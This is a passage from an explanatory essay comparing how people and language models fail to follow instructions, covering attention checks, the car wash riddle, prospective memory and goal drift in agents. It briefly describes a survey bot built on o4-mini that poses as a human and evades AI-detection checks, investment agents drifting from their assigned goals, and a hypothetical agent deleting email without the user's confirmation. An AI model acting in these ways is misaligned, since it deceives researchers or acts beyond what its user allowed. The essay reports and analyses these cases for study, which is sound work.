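| Students with no such plans | 87 | 28.7% |
| Students with no such plans, supervised | 57 | 14.0% |
| New York University, first study | 213 | 46% |
| New York University, second study | 144 | 35% |

The first three groups worked on paper and had to write "I read the instructions". Supervision halved the failure rate among the less interested students, so much of the problem seems to be lack of effort. Oppenheimer and colleagues call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best. Shorter instructions help, but some people still fail to follow them. About 7% of more than 1,000 undergraduates failed to follow a two-sentence request to click a blue circle and instead marked a rating scale that had no question attached.

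The two New York studies also tested whether the people who failed were unable to follow instructions or just hadn't read them. Participants imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch a soda, and said how much they would pay. For some the soda came from a fancy resort, and for others from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort's soda, but only if they notice where it comes from. In the first study, those who passed the check offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's, while those who failed showed no reliable difference. In the second study, participants had to pass the check before they reached the soda question. Of the 50 who failed at first, 35 passed on the second try, and one needed five tries. Once they had passed, the 50 offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else.

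The second study is the better evidence. In the first, the answers of those who failed varied so much that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the second, people behaved normally once they were made to read the instructions, which is good evidence that they had the competence all along.

Skipping an instruction is hard to place among the three stages of failure. Someone who never reads an instruction hasn't misunderstood it, so "comprehension failure" isn't quite right. Deliberately not reading it to save time is close to a violation, while skimming it out of habit is more like a slip.

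A language model can't skip text in this way, because every token in the prompt enters the computation. Models also do very well on attention checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that fills in online surveys while posing as a person with a made-up age, income and education. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks from the research literature, 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.2%. Oppenheimer and colleagues used different checks, but the gap between 0.2% and the 14 to 46% of people who failed theirs is too large for that to matter much.

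There was one instruction that the program disobeyed every time. It told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. Westwood's standing instructions had told it to answer as a human would, so this was a conflict between two instructions and says little about reading. (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger to survey research, which is a separate question from how well models pass the checks.)

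Xu and Malkin's survey about drones, reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), included a multiple-choice comprehension question after an explanatory paragraph. ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the participants suspected of using AI did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users had a model write their longer answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

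Recruitment may also explain the result. About 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs whose data had a poor reputation long before chatbots. Nearly all the other participants came from Prolific, a rival that caters to academics, so the comparison may be mostly between the two sites' participants. Under either explanation, the wrong answers look like human inattention.

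### Reading just enough

People who do read can still miss an important word. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated this, warned participants that some questions might be distorted. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, participants who knew the story still gave the Moses answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. The rate fell to 26.5% when the experimenters put Moses at the start of a statement and asked whether it was true.

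A common explanation is that readers usually settle for a "good enough" version of a sentence and answer from that, without working out its full meaning. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* gives another example, "More people have been to Russia than I have". Most people accept the sentence, and are then surprised that they can't say what it means. Good-enough reading normally works, because speakers rarely swap one biblical figure for another. It fails when the unusual word is important, as it often is in an instruction. Someone who has written many summaries of "about 100 words" could easily read "at most 100 words" as the same request.

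In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and models the same garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong reading partway through, to see whether both misread in similar ways. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then reaches "ran" and has to start again. The first reading often lingers, leaving the reader believing both that the deer ran and that the man hunted it.

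People answered simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, correctly 95.4% of the time. On questions aimed at the misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer, they managed 37.0%. Amouyal and colleagues varied the sentences to find out why:

- Putting the clauses in the other order ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") removes the false start, and people did better.
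- Replacing the deer with a child makes the misreading implausible. People did much better, and this mattered more than the word order.
- Verbs like "wash" don't need an object, since a boy can simply wash. People did better on these too.

Many of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, showed the same pattern, and the stronger ones tended to show it more clearly. The sentences that were hard for larger models also matched more closely those that were hard for people. OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate, averaging 78%. In terms of the five senses of "the same mistake", people and models failed under the same conditions and to some extent on the same items, but at different rates.

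The rates are hard to compare because the tasks differed slightly. People saw one word at a time, each for 0.4 seconds, could not look back, and then had five seconds to answer. They would probably do better with the sentence on a page. The models received the whole sentence at once, which makes their errors more surprising.

Some of the "errors" may also be sensible guesses. Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as the right answer to whether the man hunted the deer, but they acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". If a deer runs into the woods while a man is hunting, he may well be hunting the deer. That would explain why plausibility mattered so much, even in sentences with no false start. Another of their tests avoids this problem by asking models to split each sentence into two, which requires deciding which one the deer belongs in. Almost all the models were right more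 than 90% of the time on the reordered sentences, but all of them did worse on the garden-path versions, so they did misread some of the grammar.

### Misleading and reversed instructions

Around 2021, researchers noticed that language models could do well on a task even when the instruction had nothing to do with it, which suggested that the models weren't really reading their instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson et al., 2023) found that people also ignored irrelevant instructions and did the task that the material seemed to call for. But when instructions were deliberately misleading, people followed them and models did not. Only the result with misleading instructions counts against the models, though without the human comparison, the result with irrelevant instructions would have seemed just as bad.

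Reversed instructions were harder still for models of that period. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) took nine sets of questions and changed instructions such as "generate the correct answer" to ask for an incorrect one. Larger versions of GPT-3 did better on the original instruction and worse on the reversed one. Their average over the two stayed near 50%, the score a model would get if it treated both instructions as the same. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, also got worse at the reversed versions as it got larger. Three 13-year-olds beat the best method by about 31 percentage points, a large gap but from a tiny sample.

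Newer models seem to handle negation much better, at least when everything they need is in the prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in terms that fit two people, then add a fact that rules one out. Their example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and asks whether it is Einstein or Fermi. A model that overlooks the "not" will choose Einstein. The researchers tested four model families at two levels of reasoning effort. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of these eight setups made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. When the models were given only the names and had to recall the facts themselves, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

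### The car wash question

In a riddle that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The request doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, so a model can comply with every word of it and still give useless advice.

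Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models and made them choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then ran each model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five reliable models were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Most wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Some right answers rested on equally poor reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single run on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It gave the same reasoning in all ten later runs but recommended walking each time.

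Many people said that humans would fail too. Wunderlich used Rapidata, a company that collects human answers online, to give 10,000 people the same two choices, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that this is a better score than 48 of the 53 models got, but in the ten-run results it is better than 46, because the other seven scored 80% or more.

The 71.5% baseline could be measuring how many people read the question as much as how many can work out the answer. Wunderlich describes people with "two buttons and no time to think", and mentions no check on whether they read the question. A skimmer who catches only "50 meters" and "walk or drive" will nearly always say "walk". If everyone who read the question answered correctly, about 28.5% of participants skimming would explain the whole result, which is well within the range of failure rates that Oppenheimer and colleagues found. Random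 guessing seems a less likely explanation, because half of the guessers would be right by luck, so 57% of participants would have had to guess.

Some people also object that the question is ambiguous. It doesn't say where the car is, so the car could already be at the car wash. And since nobody would normally ask whether to drive a car to a car wash, a cooperative listener may assume there's some reason walking is an option. These are fair complaints, but they don't fit most of the models' answers. An answer that assumed the car was already there would presumably have mentioned it, but most of the answers were about fuel and exercise.

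Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this directly by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each of several conditions. With no other instructions, the model never said "drive". When the prompt also said that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, which removes any doubt about the car, the model was still right only 30% of the time.

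Opper, which published Wunderlich's test, sells access to language models and so has a commercial interest in the result. The post recommends "context engineering", meaning that developers should supply models with examples and background, and promotes Opper's own tools for doing so. Anyone can check the counts, because the full results are available to download. The commercial interest matters more for the conclusion that ordinary business software is at risk, which one riddle can't establish.

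### Removing the hidden requirement

A model that answers "drive" may have worked out that the car needs to be at the destination, or it may just tend to favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated the two by varying the trip's distance and purpose independently. They compared trips to a car wash, where driving is right at any distance, with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each, they tested 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the probabilities that seven openly available models assigned to "walk" and "drive".

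The score is the log probability of "walk" minus the log probability of "drive", so a positive score means "walk" is more probable. If a model accounts for the fact that the car must be at the car wash, its score for that trip should be negative at every distance.

None of the models behaved like that. The car wash scores started lower than the coffee shop scores but fell with distance in the same way. The purpose of the trip shifted each model somewhat towards driving, by a roughly constant amount, and distance accounted for the remaining change. Six of the seven favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

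The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving at 100 metres. But it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its choice. In Wunderlich's test, which used a shorter distance and asked for a reason, the same model was right once in ten runs, so a single correct answer to one riddle is poor evidence of how a model reasons.

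Li and colleagues then built a broader test called CORE-100, with 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions. In the first version a hidden requirement applies, and in the second a small edit removes it. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that is easy to carry. Five human raters judged each version, and a scenario stayed in only if at least four agreed on the answer and the edit reversed it. Ten models answered each version seven times.

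The measure is the share of cautious answers (such as "drive") when the requirement applies, minus the share when it doesn't. A model that always answers "drive" scores zero, even though it gets every question right when the requirement applies.

| | Cautious answer when needed | Cautious answer when not needed | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
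| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

All ten models more often applied a requirement that wasn't there than missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that never failed Wunderlich's question, made no errors when the requirement applied but came fourth overall because it was also cautious in many cases where it didn't. The human figures are somewhat inflated, since the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. Still, 96% is well above Rapidata's 71.5%. These raters were trained and paid $35 an hour, and they presumably read the questions more carefully than Rapidata's respondents did.

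Models still make the original kind of mistake. They answered correctly 73% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. These were the versions available in July 2026, so newer models may do better. Progress is harder to judge because the riddle is famous and its answer may be in a model's training text. Li and colleagues' paired versions partly guard against this, since a memorised "drive" is wrong in half of them.

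Pairing also casts doubt on some apparent fixes. In Jo's experiment, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised its score from 0 to 85%. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the difference score, by 4 points. A fourth prompt, to imagine that the most obvious object or place was missing, made DeepSeek R1 far more cautious on questions where caution wasn't needed but barely changed its answers to questions where it was.

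The model's written answers suggest that the 85% reflects a correct reading of the task rather than a new preference for driving. In all 17 successful runs, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described it as getting the person there. Jo never asked a version of the question in which walking was right, so a new preference for driving is still possible in principle.

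Models that grade answers can make a related error. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark responses to both versions of the scenarios. When its marking instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, it enforced that requirement even where it no longer applied, marking 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited version as wrong. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no errors in 480 cases.

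### Comprehension or reasoning

Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt states the requirement openly. They used 500 everyday questions with two options each. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. In another, the payroll office scans receipts but the toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. (A copy, so that the original can go to the agency.)

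| Model | Errors out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 182 | 36.4% |

GPT wrote the scenarios, and a few of the official answers are debatable. In one scenario, the official answer is to text a lighting operator during a live show rather than tap them on the shoulder, but the better choice probably depends on the operator. Debatable answers can't explain a tenfold difference between models that answered the same questions, though.

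Because these prompts state the requirement, the models' errors can't all come from failing to guess something unsaid. Hu and colleagues think the models follow a familiar association, such as the one between a short distance and walking, instead of the detail that decides the case. Their scientist questions support part of this. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low reasoning effort, about the deciding facts separately. It still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of the questions where it knew both facts, so it sometimes failed to use what it knew. The researchers couldn't see the training text, so they couldn't show that frequent associations caused the errors.

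Whether the car wash error is a comprehension failure or a reasoning failure depends on what counts as understanding a request. On a narrow view, it is a reasoning failure, because the models correctly identified that the user wanted a clean car and was choosing between walking and driving, but failed to infer that the car had to be at the car wash. On a broader view, anyone who understands "I want to wash my car" already knows that the car has to be there, much as anyone who understands the Ark question should notice that Moses is the wrong man. The error is then a comprehension failure, because the models answered a different question, about the best way to cover a short distance.

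The experiments mostly favour the narrow view. In Li and colleagues' study, the purpose of the trip moved all seven models towards driving, so they had registered it, but the short distance outweighed it in six. After a plain prompt, Claude corrected itself 95% of the time when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. That question is leading and, like Newman's interview, directs the model back to the text. The best evidence for a real misreading is the three failed runs in which Claude described the task as getting the person to the car wash.

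In about a tenth of the failures Jo recorded, the model wrote that the car needed to be at the car wash but still recommended walking, so it must have noticed the requirement. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), shows how this can happen. With the same four-step instructions and little else in the prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then put those steps inside the long prompt of a commercial interview coach, which also told the model to lead with specifics, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 30%. In one run the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then went through all four steps and correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

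## Forgetting an instruction while doing the task

After reading an instruction correctly, a person or model has to retain it until it's time to act on it. In the example request, the ban on commas applies from the first word, but the writer can't add "Over to you" until the summary is complete. By then a person has spent several minutes thinking about the article, and a model has produced a hundred or more tokens about it.

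### Remembering to act later

Prospective memory is memory for things one intends to do later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People who forget and walk past the postbox could usually say, if asked, that they have a letter to post, but the task requires them to remember it unprompted at the right moment.

Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, devised a laboratory test in which young and old people did a task and had to perform an extra action whenever a certain event occurred. The older people did worse on ordinary memory tests but remembered the extra action about as well as the young, so the two kinds of memory seem to be partly separate. In a common version of the test, which *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* describes, people judge whether strings of letters are real words and press a special key if the word names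 an animal, with no reminder of the key once they have started.

*Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* (Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues, 2003) shortened the delay between cue and action to seconds. Forty students worked through 32 one-minute tasks, such as trivia questions, arithmetic and choosing synonyms. Whenever the screen turned red, they had to wait until the current task ended, 5, 15 or 40 seconds later, and then press the slash key. Some pilot participants had crossed their fingers as a reminder, so the experimenters gave everyone a dummy response box to keep their hands busy.

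Half of the students had no other task during the delay, and they remembered to press the key 92% of the time. The other half also had to listen to a stream of digits and count pairs of odd ones, and they remembered 76% of the time. When the experimenters interrupted a 40-second delay with 15 seconds of a different task, the rate fell from 90% to 58% for the undistracted students, but only from 75% to 70% for the distracted ones. Afterwards, all forty students could say what they should have done when the screen turned red, so the missed key presses were lapses and not misunderstandings.

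The length of the delay made no detectable difference. If intentions simply faded, people should forget more after 40 seconds than after 5. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but *Delaying execution of intentions* (McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues, 2004) also found that longer delays had no significant effect, while interruptions did. Einstein and colleagues think that people refresh the intention in spare moments, and that a second task uses up those moments. In two further experiments, though, advising people to rehearse the instruction or to form a specific plan of when to act did not reduce forgetting.

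### Leaving out the last step

A post-completion error is the omission of a step that comes after the main goal is achieved. *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (Byrne and Bovair, 1997) gives the usual example of taking the cash from a cash machine and leaving the card behind. Writing "Over to you" after a summary is a step of this kind, since the summary is complete without it.

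Byrne and Bovair used a game in which the player switches on a tracking device, destroys an enemy ship and then has to switch the tracker off. Players with a large working memory and nothing else to remember left the tracker on about 15% of the time, while those with a small working memory who also had to recall letters left it on about 75% of the time (reported in Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008, *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*).

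In one experiment, Li, Blandford and colleagues had students run a simulated doughnut machine. The student filled an order, read a report on how many doughnuts the machine had made, and then had to clean the machine before taking the next order. On some orders, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted the work.

| Interruption | Cleaning step omitted |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Earlier in the order | 8.9% |
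| Just before cleaning | 29.8% |

The researchers left out two participants who never cleaned the machine, because these two may not have known about the step, in which case they could not have forgotten it.

Their explanation is that each step of a routine reminds the person of the next. An early interruption does little harm because the person resumes the routine, and the later steps still lead to the cleaning. An interruption just before the cleaning breaks that link, and the intention decays during it. The screen also made the job look finished, and a signal was already directing the student to the next order. This explanation relies partly on decay, which the results with the red screen don't support, but the broken link and the competing signal might be enough to explain the forgetting.

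Li, Blandford and colleagues describe a study by Chung and Byrne in which a visual cue just before the last step stopped people from forgetting it, while a fixed cue shown earlier in the task had no reliable effect. In another study, praise and retraining worked no better than practice alone. The error did disappear when the designers moved the step to before the goal was reached, much as a cash machine can hold back the money until the customer has taken the card.

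### Breaking a rule one can recite

Goal neglect, or knowing a rule without acting on it, first attracted attention in patients with frontal lobe damage. Duncan and Baddeley recount some of the cases in *The central executive component of working memory*. The neurologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on, and some said "I must raise my hand!" without moving. Another patient, holding scissors and string, had been told not to cut yet. He cut anyway, while saying "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

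Duncan's group built a test that produces the same failure more predictably. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers flash up, one pair every 0.4 seconds, and the participant reads aloud only the letters on one side. After the tenth pair, a plus sign means "watch the right side from now on" and a minus sign means "watch the left". People who neglect this rule keep reading from the side they started on. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* explains that the test was originally meant for patients, but that healthy people turned out to neglect the rule too.

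Healthy people often forget to follow an instruction while doing a task. In one experiment, 88 adults each learned two sets of five rules and had to explain every rule correctly before starting. Even so, they neglected 28% of the rules, meaning they responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for the rule. In 65% of those cases, they could still state the rule at the end.

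How busy a person is during the task doesn't seem to explain this. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment in which participants saw two digits inside coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in colour or form, but not both, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they had to do nothing. A typical error was to press the key when the shapes matched in both.

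One group also learned a second task, adding the digits whenever no shapes surrounded them. The experimenters then told this group that no such trials would come up, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same work, but the group with the extra instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule.

In Bhandari and Duncan's own experiments, extra rules did this only when they belonged to the same part of the task as the neglected rule. The neglect also developed over the first few trials, when people were first turning the instructions into actions. The students with the red screen who forgot the slash key lost an intention because other work interfered, whereas people who neglect a rule may never have built it into how they did the task.

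### Giving a model a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested language models for prospective memory failures. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 kinds of constraint. Each prompt contained a task and a constraint, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added the words "Additionally, please also complete the following" and a second task, which was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic word problems, or a news article to summarise. The study used over 8,000 prompts across all its experiments, and programs did all the checking.

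| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

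Compliance with the constraint fell in every case. Mittal reports drops of 2 to 21 percentage points, but the published figures range from 1.1 to 19.5. DeepSeek and Llama complied more often with three problems than with one, so more arithmetic did not always mean more failures. The figures for five problems are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for o4-mini, for example, runs from about 54% to 80%.

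The drop in compliance depended heavily on the kind of constraint. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall at all, and only DeepSeek got worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, so the model is constantly applying it, whereas a closing phrase is needed only after hundreds of tokens about other things.

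That explanation does not fit well with the results for the rule to write everything in capitals. This rule also applies at every token, yet compliance with it fell by 17 to 22 points in all three models. Mittal also counts two other badly affected constraints as end-of-answer requirements: writing the answer in JSON (a data format) and using an exact number of bullet points. Neither has much to do with the end of an answer, and the study's appendix lists them under other headings. Anything the model adds for the second task can break these constraints, as it can the closing-phrase requirement. For example, an arithmetic solution in bullet points pushes the count past the required number.

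Most of these differences are uncertain because each kind of constraint had only six prompts. Failing one prompt in all three runs lowers a model's rate by 17 points. The result for prohibitions is more reliable because it reappeared in another experiment with different prompts, where all three models avoided commas every time.

### Whether the models forgot

In one of Mittal's prompts, o4-mini had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great and finish it with "Peace!", with no words after that. The added task was to summarise a news article. The model wrote the song, ended it with "Peace!" and then gave the summary. The checker recorded a failure because "Peace!" was not at the very end of the response.

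It is hard to call this forgetting, because the model did end the song with "Peace!", as many people would have. To pass, it would have had to put the summary before the song or save "Peace!" until after the summary, and the prompt asked for neither. If the model made an error at all, it misjudged what the instruction applied to, which would make this a comprehension failure.

Mittal inspected all 187 answers in which a model got the second task right but broke a constraint it had kept when there was no second task. The categories in the appendix suggest that the rap song was fairly typical:

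| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept the rule in the first task and dropped it in the second | 55 |
| Kept the required layout in the first task and changed it in the second | 51 |
| Wrote the required ending after the first task and then continued | 44 |
| Applied a rule for the whole answer to one part of it | 19 |
| Missed a required element or length | 18 |

By these labels, the model had followed the instruction somewhere in its answer in 169 of the 187 failures (90%). In the 44 cases with an ending, the model performed the delayed action at a plausible moment, whereas a student who forgets to press the slash key never presses it.

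Not all of these cases were ambiguous, however. One prompt said "Do not use commas in your response" and asked for a more sophisticated version of a sentence. DeepSeek rewrote the sentence without commas but then used two in the arithmetic that followed, which was plainly part of the response. The model may have taken "response" to mean the rewritten sentence, or it may have forgotten the rule when it moved on to a different kind of text, and the answer doesn't show which.

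The labels are also a little imprecise. Mittal's first example of a rule that lapsed between tasks comes from a prompt with only one task, a trivia question that Llama had to answer entirely in capitals. Llama wrote 95% of the letters in capitals but twice wrote "Binnacle". This looks more like a slip in which the model reverted to the usual way of writing the word.

Putting the second task first would be a better test. The answer would then end with the song, and leaving off "Peace!" would be much closer to a human lapse. Giving people the same prompts, which the study didn't do, would also help.

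### What the reminder did

In Mittal's study, compliance recovered with a different prompt to between 90 and 100% for every model and every added task, often above the rate with no added task. The new prompt stated the constraint under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions.

But the new prompt also dropped the essay that the model originally had to write in capitals before answering a trivia question. It contained only the trivia question and an instruction to put the entire response in capitals. This shortened the answers (from an average of 558 tokens to 248 when the question was trivia) and made it clear that the rule covered the whole answer. Mittal acknowledges changing several features of the prompt at once, so we can't tell from the recovery what the reminder itself contributed.

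Another experiment in the same study comes closer to isolating the reminder's effect. Its prompts combined up to five constraints with a short writing task, and only the final reminder changed. On average, the reminder raised joint compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. It seemed to lower compliance in some combinations, but each combination had only ten prompts, so a single answer could shift the result by 10 points. The experiment also excluded closing phrases and JSON, the two constraints with the largest single drops, so it can't show whether a reminder would reverse those drops.

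Mittal likens the reminder to the cues that help people's prospective memory. But the reminder comes before the answer starts, which is too early for a phrase that belongs at the end. In the tracker game, the early cue had no effect on people, and the cue that worked came just before the forgotten step.

The study also reports that formatting constraints make models worse at the tasks themselves. On single problems, adding a constraint lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points across the three models. The headline figure is a much larger fall in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy, from 93% to 27%, but it compares single problems without a constraint to sets of three with one. The study gives no score for sets of three without a constraint. Accuracy rose again to 54% with sets of five, which is odd if the load caused the fall.

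A token limit may explain some of o4-mini's poor performance. Mittal capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model's working before the answer counts toward that cap. With several problems to solve, o4-mini could have run out of tokens before it finished, which would lower both accuracy and compliance even if it had not forgotten the instruction.

### Long runs by agents

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can use tools, see the results and decide what to do next. After a few hours, the original instruction may come before a hundred thousand tokens of tool results, incoming messages and the agent's own decisions.

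Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured what they call goal drift, the tendency of an agent to move away from its assigned goal over time. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In some runs the goal was to maximise profits, and in others it was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but none directly told them to change their goal.

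The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable stocks when left alone, minus the share it put into them under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. All the agents drifted significantly less when the prompt added that profit (or low emissions) was their "one and only goal" and that they should completely ignore the other.

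As in Mittal's study, a longer, firmer prompt reduced the failures, but it again changed what the instruction said as well as its emphasis. A fund manager told only to maximise profits might reasonably pay attention when the fund's own investors complain about emissions. The longer prompt rules this out. Some of the drift under the plain prompt may therefore have come from a judgement about what the investors wanted, and not from forgetting the original instruction.

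A second experiment is closer to prospective memory. The system prompt gave the agent a long-term goal, such as cutting emissions, but told it to pursue profits until the fund reached a target size. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool, notice when it had reached the target, return to the original goal and sell the high-emission stocks. All four models drifted more from the original goal when the profit-seeking phase was longer.

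In the experiments with the red screen, by contrast, a longer wait made no difference. But for an agent, a longer first phase, besides lengthening the wait, fills the text with more examples of the agent buying high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues found that drift went along with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text. The n-back models drifted similarly once a few of their own wrong answers had accumulated.

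Length alone evidently does not make an agent lose its goal. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between a long text and one full of contrary examples still matters.

### Decay, competition and deletion

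The human evidence favours interference over decay as the cause of forgetting, at least for delays under a minute. A model has no equivalent of decay while its input stays the same. The instruction's tokens do not change during an answer, and an hour's pause in a conversation has no effect unless someone adds text.

The instruction's effect on the next token can change. Mittal suggests that during a demanding task, the model's internal activity becomes mostly about that task, so the instruction has less influence. This would be a form of interference, and it resembles the explanation that Einstein and colleagues give for people. The study examined only the models' answers, though, so this remains a guess. Testing it would require the probes and interventions described earlier.

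Mittal's second task added both more instructions and more work. In people, instructions alone were enough to cause goal neglect, even when they went unused. A simpler experiment would be to give a model instructions for an extra task, tell it not to do that task, and see whether compliance with the original constraint still falls.

An instruction can also be deleted from the model's input. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. When a conversation or an agent's run outgrows this window, the software has to make room, either by dropping the oldest messages or by replacing the full text with a summary written by a model. If an instruction was in the removed text and isn't in a summary, it can no longer affect what the model writes.

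Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a large inbox and to check with them before deleting anything. Hundreds of emails later, the software replaces the conversation with a summary of the task: the user wants a tidy inbox, the receipts are done and the newsletters are next. All of this is accurate, but a record of finished and remaining work can easily omit a condition that hasn't come up yet, and the agent may then delete the newsletters without asking. A summary can also weaken the condition to something like "be careful with deletions", which an agent could follow without checking with the user.

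The closest human parallel is a nurse who takes over a patient from a colleague whose handover note omits an instruction. The nurse never received the instruction, so could not have forgotten it. The model is in the same position after the summary, although the user sees one continuous conversation and will probably feel that the model forgot.

Deletion is also unusually easy to diagnose. A developer who has kept the logs can check whether the model's exact input contained the instruction, whereas psychologists have to infer what was in a participant's mind when it was time to act. If the instruction was there, the failure lies in how the model processed or used it, and clearer wording or a better-timed reminder might help.

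If the instruction was missing, rewording it would do little good, since the next summary could drop the new wording too. The software can instead copy standing instructions word for word into each new context, without summarising them. It can also block actions that are as hard to undo as deleting email until the user confirms them, which works whether or not the model still has the instruction.

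## Habits and examples that override the instruction

A writer can have an instruction clearly in mind and still, out of habit, do something more familiar. Norman called this a capture error. In one of his examples, a person counting pages at a photocopier went on from ten to "Jack, Queen, King", having recently played cards. Reason collected similar slips. One person who had decided to give up sugar sprinkled it on their cornflakes anyway, and another headed a letter with their old address after moving house.

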